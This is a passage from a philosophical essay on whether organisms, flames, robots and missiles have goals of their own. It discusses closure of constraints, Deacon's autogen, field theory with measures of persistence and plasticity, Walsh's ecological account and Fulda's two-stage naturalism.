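The theory may apply to too many things. Bickhard, whom Mossio and Bich quote, points out that a candle flame supplies its own fuel, keeps itself hot enough to burn, and creates a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries away waste gases. Flames and hurricanes are dissipative structures, ordered patterns that form and last while energy flows through matter. If they maintain themselves by their own activity, then by this theory a flame seems to have the goal of continuing to burn.

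Some researchers hold that the overall pattern of a flame or storm is itself a constraint, which acts on its surroundings and so keeps the pattern going. Others hold that the pattern is only a result, fully determined by outside conditions. Mossio and Bich left the question open, but accepted that if such patterns do constrain themselves, they have intrinsic goals, though minimal ones. A flame has at most one constraint of its own, with no division of labour, so none of its parts would have a function.

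The concession creates a problem, because the argument about norms then applies to flames too. A flame has to melt wax or it will go out, just as a cell has to renew its membrane or die. Yet few people think a flame makes a mistake when it goes out. Either flames are subject to a standard that people have overlooked, or needing to do something in order to last is not enough to create a standard.

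It may be unclear how many constraints a flame has. The flame melts a hollow in the top of the candle, and the hollow holds the liquid wax that feeds the flame. Someone could count the hollow and the rising column of hot air as two constraints that depend on each other, which would amount to closure. Samuel Cusimano and Beckett Sterner object that what counts as a constraint varies with a researcher's interests. Nahas and Sachs reply that biologists make such choices whenever they model a complex system, and that the model can still be useful. This is a fair defence of closure as a research tool, but they accept that the boundary matters for philosophical purposes. If whether a flame has closure depends on a researcher's interests, then so does whether it has a goal, and such goals are observer-relative.

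### Deacon's autogen

The American anthropologist Terrence Deacon excludes flames because they use up what they depend on. The faster a candle burns, the sooner it goes out. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, call a process terminal if it runs towards a state in which it can go no further, as a falling stone does. Living things need self-organising processes to create order, but must also keep those processes from exhausting their supplies. Deacon's solution is to link two of them so that each stops the other from running down. He calls the hypothetical result an autogen and models it on a simple virus, which has a protein shell around its genetic material. The autogen works as follows:

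1. Two catalysts, A and B, each speed up the production of the other from raw materials nearby. By itself, this process accelerates until the raw materials run short and the catalysts drift apart.
2. The reactions also produce molecules that fit together into a closed shell. By itself, shell-building stops when the supply of these molecules runs low.
3. Shell molecules are most plentiful where the catalysts are most active, so shells tend to form there and enclose some of A and B. The catalysts can no longer drift apart, and the shell cuts them off from the raw materials before these run out.
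4. If something breaks the shell where raw materials are available, the catalysts start work again and a new shell forms. If the contents scatter, they may form two autogens instead of one.

Deacon and García-Valdecasas call the closed shell a target state because it preserves the ability to restart both processes. A flame has no such state, since nothing it does saves wax for later.

The difference is real but narrower than it first appears. A sealed autogen is inert, so it does nothing towards its goal until something damages it. A chipped crystal can also regrow in a solution of the right molecules, but the autogen makes its own building materials, with catalysts producing the shell that preserves them. This is very close to closure of constraints, although Deacon and García-Valdecasas insist that the autogen is defined by its thermodynamics.

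### Who benefits

García-Valdecasas argued in 2021 that Deacon's theory supplies what the organisational account lacks. In his view, constraints that depend on one another do not add up to a single individual, so he proposes a higher-order constraint that unifies them and keeps the whole from disintegrating. Like Bedau, he holds that goals require a good, meaning that someone or something must benefit. He objects that the organisational account assumes, without showing, that closure benefits the organism. He also accuses its proponents of confusing a necessary condition with a purpose. A heart is necessary for heart attacks as well as for the circulation of blood, but heart attacks are not its purpose.

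The heart attack is the easiest of these points to answer. Closure requires an effect to help sustain its cause. Circulation does this by feeding the heart, which helps to explain why the heart is still there, whereas a heart attack requires a heart but does nothing to maintain it.

Nahas and Sachs respond to the demand for a higher-order constraint by pointing out that a constraint on other constraints would itself have to consist of interlocking constraints. They are inclined to think that the organisational account already allows for this. They attribute the demand for a beneficiary to García-Valdecasas's Aristotelian idea of a final end, and say that he needs to argue for this idea over Kant's. They think which theory is preferable depends on whether someone wants a model for biologists or a way to fit values and selves into nature.

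This helps to explain the disagreement, but we still need an account of benefit to know whether a cell really has goals. Deacon's theory does not offer a better one. García-Valdecasas answers the charge that he presupposes benefit by defining the self as a physical arrangement that tends to repair and regulate itself. The self then benefits from the continuation of this arrangement. Mossio and Bich similarly identify a system's goal with its conditions of existence. Neither theory explains why continuing to exist is good for a cell but not for a vortex in a draining bath.

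### Failing without dying

Even if survival is good for an organism, it is unlikely to be the organism's only goal. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, describes a cheetah chasing a gazelle. The cheetah turns left when the gazelle does, and would have turned right if the gazelle had. Catching the gazelle is one of the cheetah's own goals, and the cheetah can fail to achieve it. A cheetah that fails usually survives to hunt again, so if its only goal were to exist, it would have been succeeding throughout the failed hunt. Fulda accepts that closure shows where agents fit among physical causes, but doubts that it adequately explains what they do.

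Some activities even work against survival. Pacific salmon swim upstream to breed and die soon afterwards. A tadpole breaks down its own gills and tail as it becomes a frog, and *With Kant, Beyond Kant* asks why it would do so if its goal were to maintain itself.

Bich concedes that in his original account with Mossio, a system was either alive, and so achieving its goal, or dead. Such a system could replace a broken part but had no other way to respond to a threat, and nobody could identify a threat until the system had failed. The shortsighted monkey is therefore as much a problem for this version as for the selected-effects account.

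His remedy is to add regulatory control. Real cells run some processes only at certain times. For example, they use glucose to make ATP, a molecule that carries energy, when their ATP supply is low, and they produce particular proteins when they need them. Bich therefore includes constraints that act on other constraints in response to conditions inside or outside the cell. One example is a kinase, an enzyme that can switch other enzymes on or off when it meets certain signal molecules.

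With this addition, Bich distinguishes between serving a goal, having one and pursuing one. A thermostat serves its owner's goal. The imaginary cell with three constraints has a goal, because its activity sustains it, but it cannot choose between ways of staying alive. A real bacterium pursues its goal, because it changes what it does to suit the circumstances.

The revised account allows for mistakes that do not kill. If a bacterium swims towards a chemical that affects its sensors as sugar does but that it cannot digest, it has directed its behaviour in a way that does not help to sustain it, although it may live for hours. The cheetah's failed hunt is similar. Accounts based on feedback and history left several possible goals, but the revised account suggests that the bacterium is after food rather than a certain signal from its sensors, because only food keeps it going.

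Flames no longer qualify, because a system with a single constraint has nothing to regulate it. Some researchers attribute closure to ecosystems, but ecosystems do not qualify either unless someone shows that they regulate themselves.

*With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains the tadpole by taking its goal at each stage to be staying alive at that stage. An unbroken series of organisations persists, rather than a fixed set of parts, so the goal changes as the animal develops. The salmon is harder to explain because it does not survive spawning. Bich lists reproduction among the activities that regulation sets in motion, but he also defines regulation by its contribution to the system's maintenance. A defender could reply that parents and offspring together form the system that maintains itself. But the goal would then belong to a line of descent rather than to the fish, which is how Mossio and Bich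 describe the evolutionary account they reject.

### What the system has to be made of

The organisational account seems to defend the strong composition requirement, that only matter organised the way living things are can have goals. That requirement could mean that goals need carbon chemistry, metabolism, or an organisation that other materials could share. Carbon does not appear in the definitions of constraint and closure. Deacon and García-Valdecasas write that a range of molecules could form an autogen, and that many other physical processes could in principle have the same organisation.

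The account requires metabolism in a broad sense, because a system with closure must take in matter and energy and use them to renew parts that would otherwise break down. Mossio and Bich expect that only very complex chemistry could achieve this, so any such system would be at least on the edge of biology. This is a prediction about materials and does not follow from the definition. A colony of steel robots that mined ore, made spare parts, and repaired themselves and their workshops would have closure. If they also adjusted their work to the condition of the colony, they would have regulation too. The account therefore sets a strong causal requirement on how parts sustain one another, and the material matters only because some materials are better suited to this than others.

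On the closure account, a robot whose parts lasted a thousand years would lack closure, and so have no goals, because it would have nothing to renew. The same robot might have closure if its parts rusted and it ran a workshop to replace them. It's strange that more durable parts should leave a robot without goals when it otherwise behaves the same, though Jonas would accept this, since he traced an animal's purposes to its needs.

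The software agent does not qualify, because people maintain the chips and power supply it runs on, and booking a seat does not renew them. The biologist Johannes Jaeger has used the organisational account to argue against artificial agents.

We can conclude that the software agent has no goals only if closure is necessary for having them. Mossio and Bich's argument supports the weaker claim that closure is one way for a goal to arise from ordinary causes without a maker or a history of selection. They were looking for a kind of teleology specific to living things, and they allow that artefacts may be teleological in a different sense. They chose their definition partly to exclude things that are not alive, so the fact that it excludes most machines is not independent evidence that machines lack goals.

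## 2012 to 2025: goals located in behaviour and its surroundings

On the organisational account, a bacterium's goal lies in the way its parts sustain one another. In 2012, the American biologist Daniel McShea suggested looking at the bacterium's surroundings instead. Nothing inside the cell indicates where the sugar in a dish is, but sugar spreads through the water, so its concentration rises towards the source from almost anywhere in the dish. McShea and his colleague Gunnar Babcock developed this idea into what they call field theory. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) use "field" to mean a physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and acts on it in a consistent way wherever it goes.

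### Guidance from outside

A field accounts for persistence and plasticity, the two features that Nagel had required of goal-directed systems. A bacterium shows persistence when it drifts off course, because it is still inside the gradient and can turn back towards the sugar. It shows plasticity because it can start from any point in the gradient. Babcock and McShea write that "the riddle in time is solved by extension in space", since the gradient already exists and a future meal does not have to cause the bacterium's present behaviour.

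A homing torpedo moves through the sound that spreads from a ship, much as the bacterium moves through sugar. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, add self-driving cars that steer by signals from phone masts, and satellite signals can also guide such cars. On their view, these machines are goal-directed in the same way as the bacterium, and it does not matter that a torpedo is made of metal or that engineers built it. Natural selection explains where bacteria came from, but not how one of them finds sugar. Field theory therefore does not separate organisms from artefacts, and it drops the strong requirements on composition and history. It requires instead that a larger structure causally guide a smaller thing inside it.

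The larger structure may lie inside an organism. The biologist Michael Levin describes experiments in which researchers cut off a flatworm's head and tail and altered the electrical state of the remaining piece. That piece grew a head at each end, and did so again after later cuts, although its genes had not changed. Babcock and McShea conclude that an electrical field across the whole body guides the cells.

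They count many other things as fields. In the Alaskan Arctic, mosquitoes can take 300 millilitres of blood a day from a single caribou, and the herds drift towards places with fewer of them, so the mosquito population is a field. The sloping bank that guides rain into a lake is also a field. They answer the objection that this covers too much by saying that the concept of a mechanism is just as broad. They also think the theory is useful because researchers who apply it will look for an outside guide. Dung beetles, for example, use the Milky Way to roll their dung away from the pile in straight lines, and they lost their way when researchers fitted them with shields that hid the sky.

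But a field does not determine the goal. Babcock and McShea call the Earth's magnetic field a sea turtle's only source of information about the way to the beach where it hatched. Yet two turtles from different beaches could meet at the same point in that field and swim off in different directions, so the difference must lie in the turtles. Similarly, the Milky Way helps a beetle keep a straight course, but it contains no information about where the dung pile is.

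Some missiles navigate without a guiding field by measuring their own acceleration, calculating their position from it, and correcting their course towards stored coordinates. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that errors would too easily throw off an animal that had only an internal map. That may explain why few animals navigate this way, but a system that navigates unreliably can still have a goal.

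### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turn the two features into numbers. They define persistence, P, as how much more often a thing moves towards its goal than it would by chance:

P = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that reduce the distance to the goal, and R is the probability that a random move would reduce it. Walls and corners affect R, but on an open line half of all random moves are towards the goal, so R is 0.5. Random movement gives a persistence of about 0, and moving towards the goal every time gives 1. Measuring persistence doesn't require disturbing the thing, because Lee and McShea treat any point on its path as a place where a disturbance might have left it.

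Plasticity, Q, measures how directly a thing reaches its goal from different distances:

Q = 1 ÷ S

To find S, a researcher groups the paths by starting distance, takes the median path length in each group, and plots these medians against the starting distances. S is the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin. If every path is direct, its length equals the starting distance, and S and Q are both 1. Detours make S larger and Q smaller.

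In an invented example, two robots look for a lamp on a long, straight track. Robot A repeatedly rolls 2 cm away from the lamp and then makes four moves of 1 cm towards it. Robot B repeatedly rolls 1 cm away from the lamp, then 1 cm towards it, then another 4 cm towards it. Each robot makes one run from each distance, so the median for each distance is the length of that run.

| Invented robot | Starting distance (cm) | Path length (cm) | Moves towards the lamp (G) | All moves (N) |
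|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| A | 8 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| A | 12 | 36 | 24 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 6 | 9 |

Adding up each robot's moves gives:

- **Robot A:** P = (48/60 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and Q = 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33.
- **Robot B:** P = (12/18 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.33, and Q = 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67.

Robot A heads the right way more often, but robot B takes a shorter path. The example also shows a weakness in the first measure, which counts moves but ignores their length. If an observer recorded robot B's two forward moves as a single move of 5 cm, its persistence would fall from 0.33 to 0, even though its path would be the same. Lee and McShea suggest that a later version could give some moves more weight than others.

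They tried the measures on *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractant called MeAsp rose steadily towards one end. In one typical stretch of the channel, 13,748 of the bacteria's 26,303 half-second moves went towards the higher concentration. The persistence was therefore (0.5227 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.045. Over many moves, this slight bias carries a bacterium up the gradient.

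Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another, further up the gradient. These figures are probably too high, because they include only bacteria that reached the line during the recording. Even a bacterium that swam at random would seem to have taken a fairly direct path if it happened to arrive in time. Lee and McShea see no reason to think that leaving out the bacteria that did not arrive distorted the slope.

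In their other experiment, one person used a single finger to search 40 times for a heat source under a metal plate. Close to the source, where the person could usually feel the warmth, persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48. Plasticity was only 0.18. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components. They don't rank the person against the bacterium, because the tasks were too different.

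Neither measure can identify the goal. Lee and McShea chose the bacteria's finishing lines arbitrarily, and *E. coli* cannot feed on MeAsp. Both measures would give the same values whether we describe the bacteria as seeking food or as seeking a certain signal from their sensors. Lee and McShea also say that the measures cannot show whether a system has a goal at all.

### Rolling balls, missing targets and proofs

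Babcock and McShea accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl is goal-directed, but only minimally. McShea and Babcock explain that goal-directedness increases with the number of levels nested inside a system and the number of such systems working in parallel. A ball has almost no internal structure, while a dung beetle has separate systems for steering, avoiding obstacles and finding mates. Yet a ball that rolled straight to the bottom would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity, far above the bacterium. So the theory has two scales of goal-directedness, which can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Internal complexity may explain how a system can pursue harder goals, but it is not obvious why it should make a goal more real.

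The ball also raises the problem of normativity. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, hold that a system with a goal must be able to miss it, as most acorns do when squirrels eat them, and argue that this is compatible with determinism. The ball meets the condition, since a crumb could stop it halfway. But the possibility of stopping halfway does not make stopping there a failure.

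The theory can account for missing targets more easily when a field is still present. The bacteria in the channel followed the attractant although there was no food at the end of it. But a torpedo in an empty sea has no sound to follow. In an example that Lee and McShea take from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, people searched for the philosopher's stone, which produces no field because it does not exist.

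For such cases, McShea and Babcock look for a field inside the brain. They suggest that a want is a large, lasting pattern of neural activity that physically surrounds the circuits for thought and movement. A man on his way to post a letter may stop to talk to a neighbour, but his wish to post it brings him back to his route. They admit that this is speculative and that neuroscience neither contradicts nor supports it.

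Even if they are right about wants, it is hard to see how a field could guide someone who is writing a proof. The wish to finish may bring a mathematician back to her desk after a phone call, but it does not indicate which line to write next, whereas a sugar gradient has a direction at every point. Lee and McShea suggest that thoughts could "move" through a space of mental states, though they concede that how to define such a space is not obvious. Even if someone defined it, the distance from one line to a finished proof would depend on logic, and McShea and Babcock require the field to physically surround what it guides.

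### Being directed and directing oneself

If the gradient guides the bacterium, the bacterium may seem to have no control over its own behaviour. Babcock and McShea respond by distinguishing between being directed and directing oneself. Two swimmers moving away from a beach illustrate the difference. A rip current controls where the first swimmer goes, carrying her out to sea although she swims against it. The second swimmer's own wants control her movements, as she swims out to escape the noise of some children.

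On this view, a system directs itself to the extent that the fields guiding its parts lie inside it. A stone falling down a well hardly directs itself. A bacterium directs itself to some degree, because it controls the flagellum that propels it, and a dung beetle directs itself much more. Even a hurricane directs itself a little, because its overall rotation shapes the eye at its centre.

Babcock and McShea conclude that a bacterium directs itself more when it is outside a food gradient, because nothing around it restricts where it goes. There it wanders aimlessly and eventually starves. They accept this result and argue that organisms do best when they give up some self-direction to their surroundings.

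But their definition of control supports the opposite conclusion. They borrow from Dennett the idea that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. A driver in thick fog controls her steering wheel, but if she decides to visit her sister instead of going home, that decision may make no reliable difference to where the car ends up. When the fog lifts, seeing the road gives her more control over her destination. The sugar gradient likewise gives a bacterium some control over where it ends up.

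A system can therefore be guided from outside and still direct itself. The more important difference between the swimmers is that the current would have carried the first one out whatever she wanted, while the second could have used the same noise to find the children if she had wanted to.

### Walsh's two counterfactuals

The philosopher Denis Walsh builds an account of goals on differences of this kind. He calls the account ecological because it concerns an organism together with its surroundings. Fulda, who defends much of it, sets out its three central terms:

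- A goal is a state that a system tends to reach and maintain, with persistence and plasticity, by adjusting which responses it makes to its affordances.
- A repertoire is the range of possible responses that enables the system to reach its goals.
- An affordance is something about the system and its surroundings together that helps or hinders those responses in pursuit of a goal.

Glucose is a chemical compound whether or not anything eats it, but it affords nourishment only to something that can digest it. If a system does something in order to reach a goal, two further claims should also be true, other things being equal:

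1. If the goal had required a different action, the system would have done that instead.
2. If the system had had a different goal, it would have done what that goal required.

The first claim is true of Fulda's cheetah, which follows the gazelle whichever way the gazelle turns. The second is true if a cheetah that turned left to follow the gazelle would have turned right if its goal had been the shade of a tree on that side. An amoeba that hunts smaller organisms has no legs or brain, but its pursuit shows the same kind of pattern, so Fulda explains it the same way.

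A marble in a bowl passes the first test only in part. It rolls toward the bottom from either side, but it would get stuck behind a small ridge that it had to climb to get there. The second test hardly applies, because it is unclear what it would mean for the marble to have a different goal in the same bowl. A thermostat passes both tests, since it switches the heater on or off as the temperature requires, and turning the dial changes what it does. But Fulda counts its goal as derived, so passing both tests is not enough to make a goal intrinsic.

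The tests are harder to apply to a bacterium. Fulda says that it swims up a glucose gradient to get nourishment, but Lee and McShea's bacteria swam towards MeAsp, which was not a way to get food. Taken at face value, this suggests that their goal was the attractant. A defender of Walsh can reply that other things were not equal, since the experimenters had supplied a misleading chemical. The defender then has to say which conditions count as normal. Millikan raised the same problem with her mice in outer space, and her solution relied on the history of selection.

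### Explaining an action without causing it

Walsh holds that goals explain actions without causing them. A causal explanation of the cheetah's turn describes how light reached its eyes, nerves fired and muscles contracted. An explanation by goals shows that the cheetah had to turn left to catch the gazelle, given where the gazelle was. Aristotle called this kind of requirement hypothetical necessity. Because the goal requires the turn but does not produce it, it can explain the turn even if the cheetah never catches the gazelle.

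Fulda argues that the causal explanation describes how one set of nerves and muscles produced the turn, but leaves out the fact that the cheetah would have done something else if the chase had required it. The explanation also treats the usefulness of the turn as incidental.

Walsh is right that one part of the explanation is not causal. Turning left brings the cheetah closer to the gazelle as a matter of geometry, and would do so even if the cheetah had run the other way. But a left turn might also have brought a nearby zebra closer to the gazelle, and the zebra didn't turn. The explanation works for the cheetah because of its present state, such as its hunger and its ability to track prey. To test the second counterfactual, an experimenter would have to change that state, perhaps by feeding the cheetah first. So even if a goal is not a cause, it explains an action only when present causes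 make the animal do what the goal requires.

### Three terms defined in a circle

Walsh's three terms, goal, repertoire and affordance, depend on one another. To know whether the slope of a bowl is an affordance for a marble, we must know whether the marble has a goal, and that requires knowing whether it responds to affordances. The definitions alone would let someone call the bottom of the bowl the marble's goal, the marble's possible paths its repertoire, and the slope an affordance.

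The two counterfactuals therefore have to exclude the marble. They also hold only "other things being equal", because a cheetah that stumbles may fail to turn right when the gazelle does. But if that phrase means "unless something stops the cheetah from doing what its goal requires", the counterfactuals become trivial. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, finds it hard to state any counterfactual analysis of goals that avoids counterexamples, circularity and triviality. He considers whether goal-directedness might instead be a real disposition or power of the system.

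Fulda accepts that the definitions are circular and treats them as the starting point of a theory about how organisms behave. This can work because people often learn terms together. A beginner at chess learns what a king is partly by learning what check is, and vice versa. Zoologists can likewise use Walsh's terms to predict what a cheetah will do. But Walsh's account does not specify which physical conditions give a system goals, so Fulda tries to supply them by combining it with the organisational account.

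## 2017 to 2025: what an account must achieve to count as naturalistic

In a June 2025 preprint, Fulda proposes two requirements for an account that naturalises goals. Causal location requires a theorist to state, without using words such as "goal" or "purpose", which physical conditions give a system its goals. Explanatory indispensability requires the theorist to show that the goal explains something those physical conditions do not. An account that met only the first requirement could identify the physical basis of goals without giving them any explanatory use, while one that met only the second could leave that physical basis unexplained.

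### The causal closure of physics

The demand for a causal location comes from the causal closure of physics, a principle unrelated to closure of constraints. Fulda quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's version: "no physical event has a cause outside the physical domain". A cheetah's left turn after a gazelle is a physical event, and no step from its eyes to its muscles needs a non-physical cause. If the cheetah's goal makes a difference to the turn, the goal must be physical or consist in physical facts.

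Closure also creates pressure to drop goals from science, by an argument like the one Kim made about mental states:

1. The physical state of the cheetah and its surroundings is a complete cause of the turn.
2. If the goal is something separate from that state, it has nothing left to cause, unless the turn has two complete causes at once.
3. If the goal consists in that state, a full description of the state already covers everything the goal does.
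4. Either way, an explanation of the turn can leave the goal out.

The last step does not follow. Causal closure rules out goals as extra forces, but describing a system by its goals could still capture something that a list of its particles misses, as describing a key by its shape does. A list of the position of every atom in a brass key covers everything that turns the lock, but it does not show that a steel key of the same shape would also turn it.

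### Fulda's dilemma

The organisational account meets the condition of causal location, because its theorists define closure of constraints in terms of energy, matter and the upkeep of parts. But Fulda argues that it fails the condition of indispensability. The account's theorists say that an activity serves a goal if the system needs the activity's effects to exist, which is a claim about causes. But a robust organism often has several ways to stay alive, so the one it uses may be sufficient without being necessary. We can know that an activity helped keep the organism alive without knowing what the organism would have done if circumstances had required something else.

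Fulda allows that the account's defenders could reply by accepting that explanations by goals are causal, denying that they can be reduced to the workings of separate parts, and rejecting the demand for anything more.

The ecological account has the opposite problem. Walsh's counterfactuals state what an organism would do if its goal or circumstances were different, so they give the goal a distinctive part in the explanation. But Walsh does not specify the mechanisms inside the organism. His defenders, including Fulda, have usually answered that biologists know enough about these mechanisms to be confident that they do not violate physics. That may be true, but it does not identify the conditions that give an organism its goals. Fulda concludes that theorists seem to face a choice between specifying where goals fit among physical causes and giving them a distinctive part in explaining behaviour.

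### Viscosity and the two grades of naturalism

Fulda traces the dilemma to two views of what makes something natural. On the more demanding view, which he calls scientific essentialism, the physical make-up of a natural kind defines it. In his example, an atom is oxygen if and only if it has eight protons, and that number also explains how oxygen behaves in chemical reactions.

The less demanding view, scientific emergentism, requires only that physical things produce the property and that the property is indispensable to some science. Viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing, meets this standard. Friction between molecules produces it, and fluids with different molecules, such as honey, water and milk, all have it. Models of flow usually treat a fluid as continuous, as if it had no molecules. Viscosity is accepted as natural even though physicists define it alongside other large-scale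 properties, such as density, and there is no minimum number of molecules at which a collection becomes a fluid.

In Fulda's view, the organisational theorists accept the essentialist standard and Walsh accepts the emergentist one. The philosopher Daniel Nicholson, for example, wrote that behaviour is good evidence of purpose but purpose depends on internal organisation. Fulda replies that "depends" is ambiguous. Honey's viscosity depends on its molecules in the sense that they cause it, but it does not follow that they define viscosity.

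He therefore proposes to naturalise goals in two stages:

1. Use Walsh's terms to define a pattern of behaviour, and show that biologists need this pattern to explain what organisms do.
2. Find the physical arrangements that produce the pattern, including closure of constraints, without making any of them part of the definition.

Fulda finds the same procedure in condensed matter physics. The Ginzburg–Landau theory gives a large-scale description of superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance. A separate theory explains how pairs of electrons produce it.

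### Does the two-stage solution work?

The comparison with viscosity shows that a scientific concept can be natural without being defined in terms of smaller parts. It also makes the circularity of Walsh's definitions less worrying, since physicists define some terms by reference to each other.

But closure of constraints is a poor candidate for what produces the pattern. The imaginary cell with three constraints has closure but cannot adapt its behaviour to its circumstances, while a thermostat can adjust the heating without closure. A cheetah's eyes, nerves and muscles let it follow a gazelle's turns, and closure explains how it stays alive to hunt. Bich's regulatory constraints are a better candidate, but then regulation produces the pattern, and closure explains only why there is an organism to regulate.

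Physicists can calculate the viscosity of a simple gas from the motion and collisions of its molecules, which explains why such different substances behave alike on a large scale, but nobody has similarly derived the way a cheetah hunts from closure of constraints. Nahas, who develops Walsh's account further, accepts that an example from physics gives the argument only limited support. He recalls Bertrand Russell's joke about the advantages of theft over honest toil, since Walsh assumes the goals and norms that the organisational theorists try to explain.

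Machines raise a further difficulty for Fulda, who regards the goals of thermostats and guided missiles as derived and reserves the word "agent" for systems with goals of their own. If agents are defined by a pattern of behaviour, a missile that shows the pattern is an agent, just as milk and honey are both fluids. To exclude the missile, Fulda has to appeal to its origin or its internal organisation, but he denies that internal organisation is part of the definition.

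He could answer that an animal's pattern is richer. Nahas compares a ball with a mouse heading for cheese at the bottom of a bowl. If something frightens the mouse, it may abandon the cheese and jump out, whereas the ball cannot take up another goal. This distinguishes the mouse from the ball and from a simple missile, but not from a machine that could change its goals, so it does not provide a general distinction between intrinsic and derived goals.

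Fulda's case for indispensability is also weaker than he suggests. A complete model of the cheetah's nervous system would include what the cheetah would have done if the gazelle had gone right, although a description of one causal sequence leaves this out. Similarly, a thermostat's rule gives its response to every temperature and every setting of the dial, which leaves little for a goal to add. Talking about goals is mainly useful for comparing different systems. A cheetah, an amoeba and a neutrophil (a white blood cell that chases bacteria) all follow their prey when it changes direction, though their mechanisms have little in common. Three separate models would miss this similarity, much as the list of atoms missed the steel key.

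DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, say that biologists do not need such generalisations in their research. They find no empirical evidence that thinking of organisms as agents can advance experiments, and argue that feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, objects that their target is broad. But he agrees that anyone who claims that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency must meet a high standard of proof. The more modest claim that goals reveal similarities between mechanisms doesn't need to meet that standard, but it still has to lead to useful research.

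Even if it does, the solution leaves normativity unexplained: it does not show how a cheetah can fail at something when honey cannot flow incorrectly. Fulda says that a goal sets a standard because it requires certain means in given circumstances, as when a cheetah has to turn left to catch a gazelle. But this takes the goal for granted, and does not explain why losing the gazelle is a failure rather than just another outcome. The philosopher Luca Corti argues that closure of constraints does not explain normativity either, and Nahas endorses his argument. Corti accepts that an organism must do certain things to exist, but points out that this does not imply that it ought to do them.

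The two-stage solution therefore shows that theorists can both describe a pattern and look for its physical basis. It does not yet explain how the proposed basis produces the pattern, or why the pattern sets a standard of success.

### What biologists and philosophers of mind need

Fulda offers one set of conditions for everyone who wants to naturalise teleology. Nahas and Sachs had argued in 2023 that no single set would work, because people naturalise teleology for different reasons.

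Some biologists hope that an account of goals will fill gaps left by a gene-centred theory of evolution, such as how organisms actively adjust their development to their surroundings. These biologists need concepts they can measure and hypotheses they can test. Their models can leave things out, or even be false in some respects, and different projects can use models that conflict. Lee and McShea's measures of persistence and plasticity may be useful for such research, as may closure of constraints in studying how the body regulates blood sugar. Neither clearly separates things that have goals from things that don't, but this matters little for these purposes.

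Philosophers of mind want to know how thought, meaning and value can belong to the natural world. John McDowell distinguishes the "realm of law", which the natural sciences describe, from the "space of reasons", in which people justify what they think and do. He argues for a conception of nature broad enough to include both. Nahas and Sachs point out that this contrast leaves out biology. If organisms act on their own behalf, the natural sciences may already have more room for meaning and value than McDowell supposed. To support this conclusion, an account of teleology must be true and must distinguish real goals from apparent ones, whether or not experimenters find it useful.

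Nahas and Sachs accuse McShea and Babcock of confusing the two projects. Because field theory treats a heat-seeking missile and a bacterium alike, McShea and Babcock infer that the distinction between intrinsic and derived goals is a mistake. Nahas and Sachs compare this to inferring from the Mercator projection that Greenland is as big as Africa. They are right that a useful model may omit a real difference, but this does not prove that the difference between missiles and bacteria is real.

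They also hold that being indispensable to biology does not settle whether goals exist. A concept may be indispensable because it is a convenient simplification, and a real feature of nature may be of no use to biologists. Fulda's condition is thus a better test of whether biologists should talk about goals than of whether goals exist. Nahas and Sachs accept that the two questions are connected. If biologists' best theories consistently did without goals, philosophers would have less reason to believe that goals exist. Nahas and Sachs doubt that one account can answer both questions, but leave the possibility open.

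### Composition

None of these philosophers divides the demands of naturalism into composition, causes and history. Fulda's causal location comes closest, because it combines the weak composition requirement with the weak causal one. Causal closure directly supports the weak composition requirement, because if a goal makes a difference to how a body moves, the system that has the goal must consist of physical things.

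Liberal naturalists, such as McDowell's followers, define nature more broadly, including values and norms even if no natural science describes them. Goals would then easily count as natural, but the definition would not explain how ordinary matter comes to have them.

Causal closure does not favour living matter, since a silicon chip obeys physics as strictly as a cell does. The strong composition requirement therefore needs support from a theory of life. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (Soto and Sonnenschein, 2025) emphasises that organisms must continually counteract entropy, or disorder, and that they make their own chemical components and reproduce. This leaves open which materials could do these things. The colony of steel robots that mined ore and rebuilt itself would meet a similar description.

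The comparison with viscosity suggests that many materials could support goals, but not that every material could. Honey and milk both flow because their molecules can slide past one another, whereas the atoms of a diamond cannot. Whether a material can support goals likewise depends on whether parts made from it can have the necessary causal organisation, so the dispute about composition becomes one about which materials allow that organisation.

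### Causes and the export of entropy

A more specific requirement comes from physics. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that any system that repeatedly reaches one end from many starting points has to export information about where it started. Suppose a machine finds a bead in one of the eight compartments of a tray and moves it to compartment 1. If the eight starting positions are equally likely, specifying where the bead began takes three yes-or-no answers, or three bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Afterwards the bead is always in compartment 1, so its entropy, which here measures how many positions it might be in, has fallen by three bits.

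But the basic laws of physics are reversible, which means that a complete description of the present would determine every earlier state. Eight different starting states of the whole system cannot all lead to exactly the same final state. The lost information must have gone somewhere, for example into the machine's memory, which starts out blank at 000:

| Bead starts in compartment | Bead ends in compartment | Memory after the move | Memory after a reset |
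|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 000 | 000 |
| 2 | 1 | 001 | 000 |
| 3 | 1 | 010 | 000 |
| 4 | 1 | 011 | 000 |
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 000 |
| 6 | 1 | 101 | 000 |
| 7 | 1 | 110 | 000 |
| 8 | 1 | 111 | 000 |

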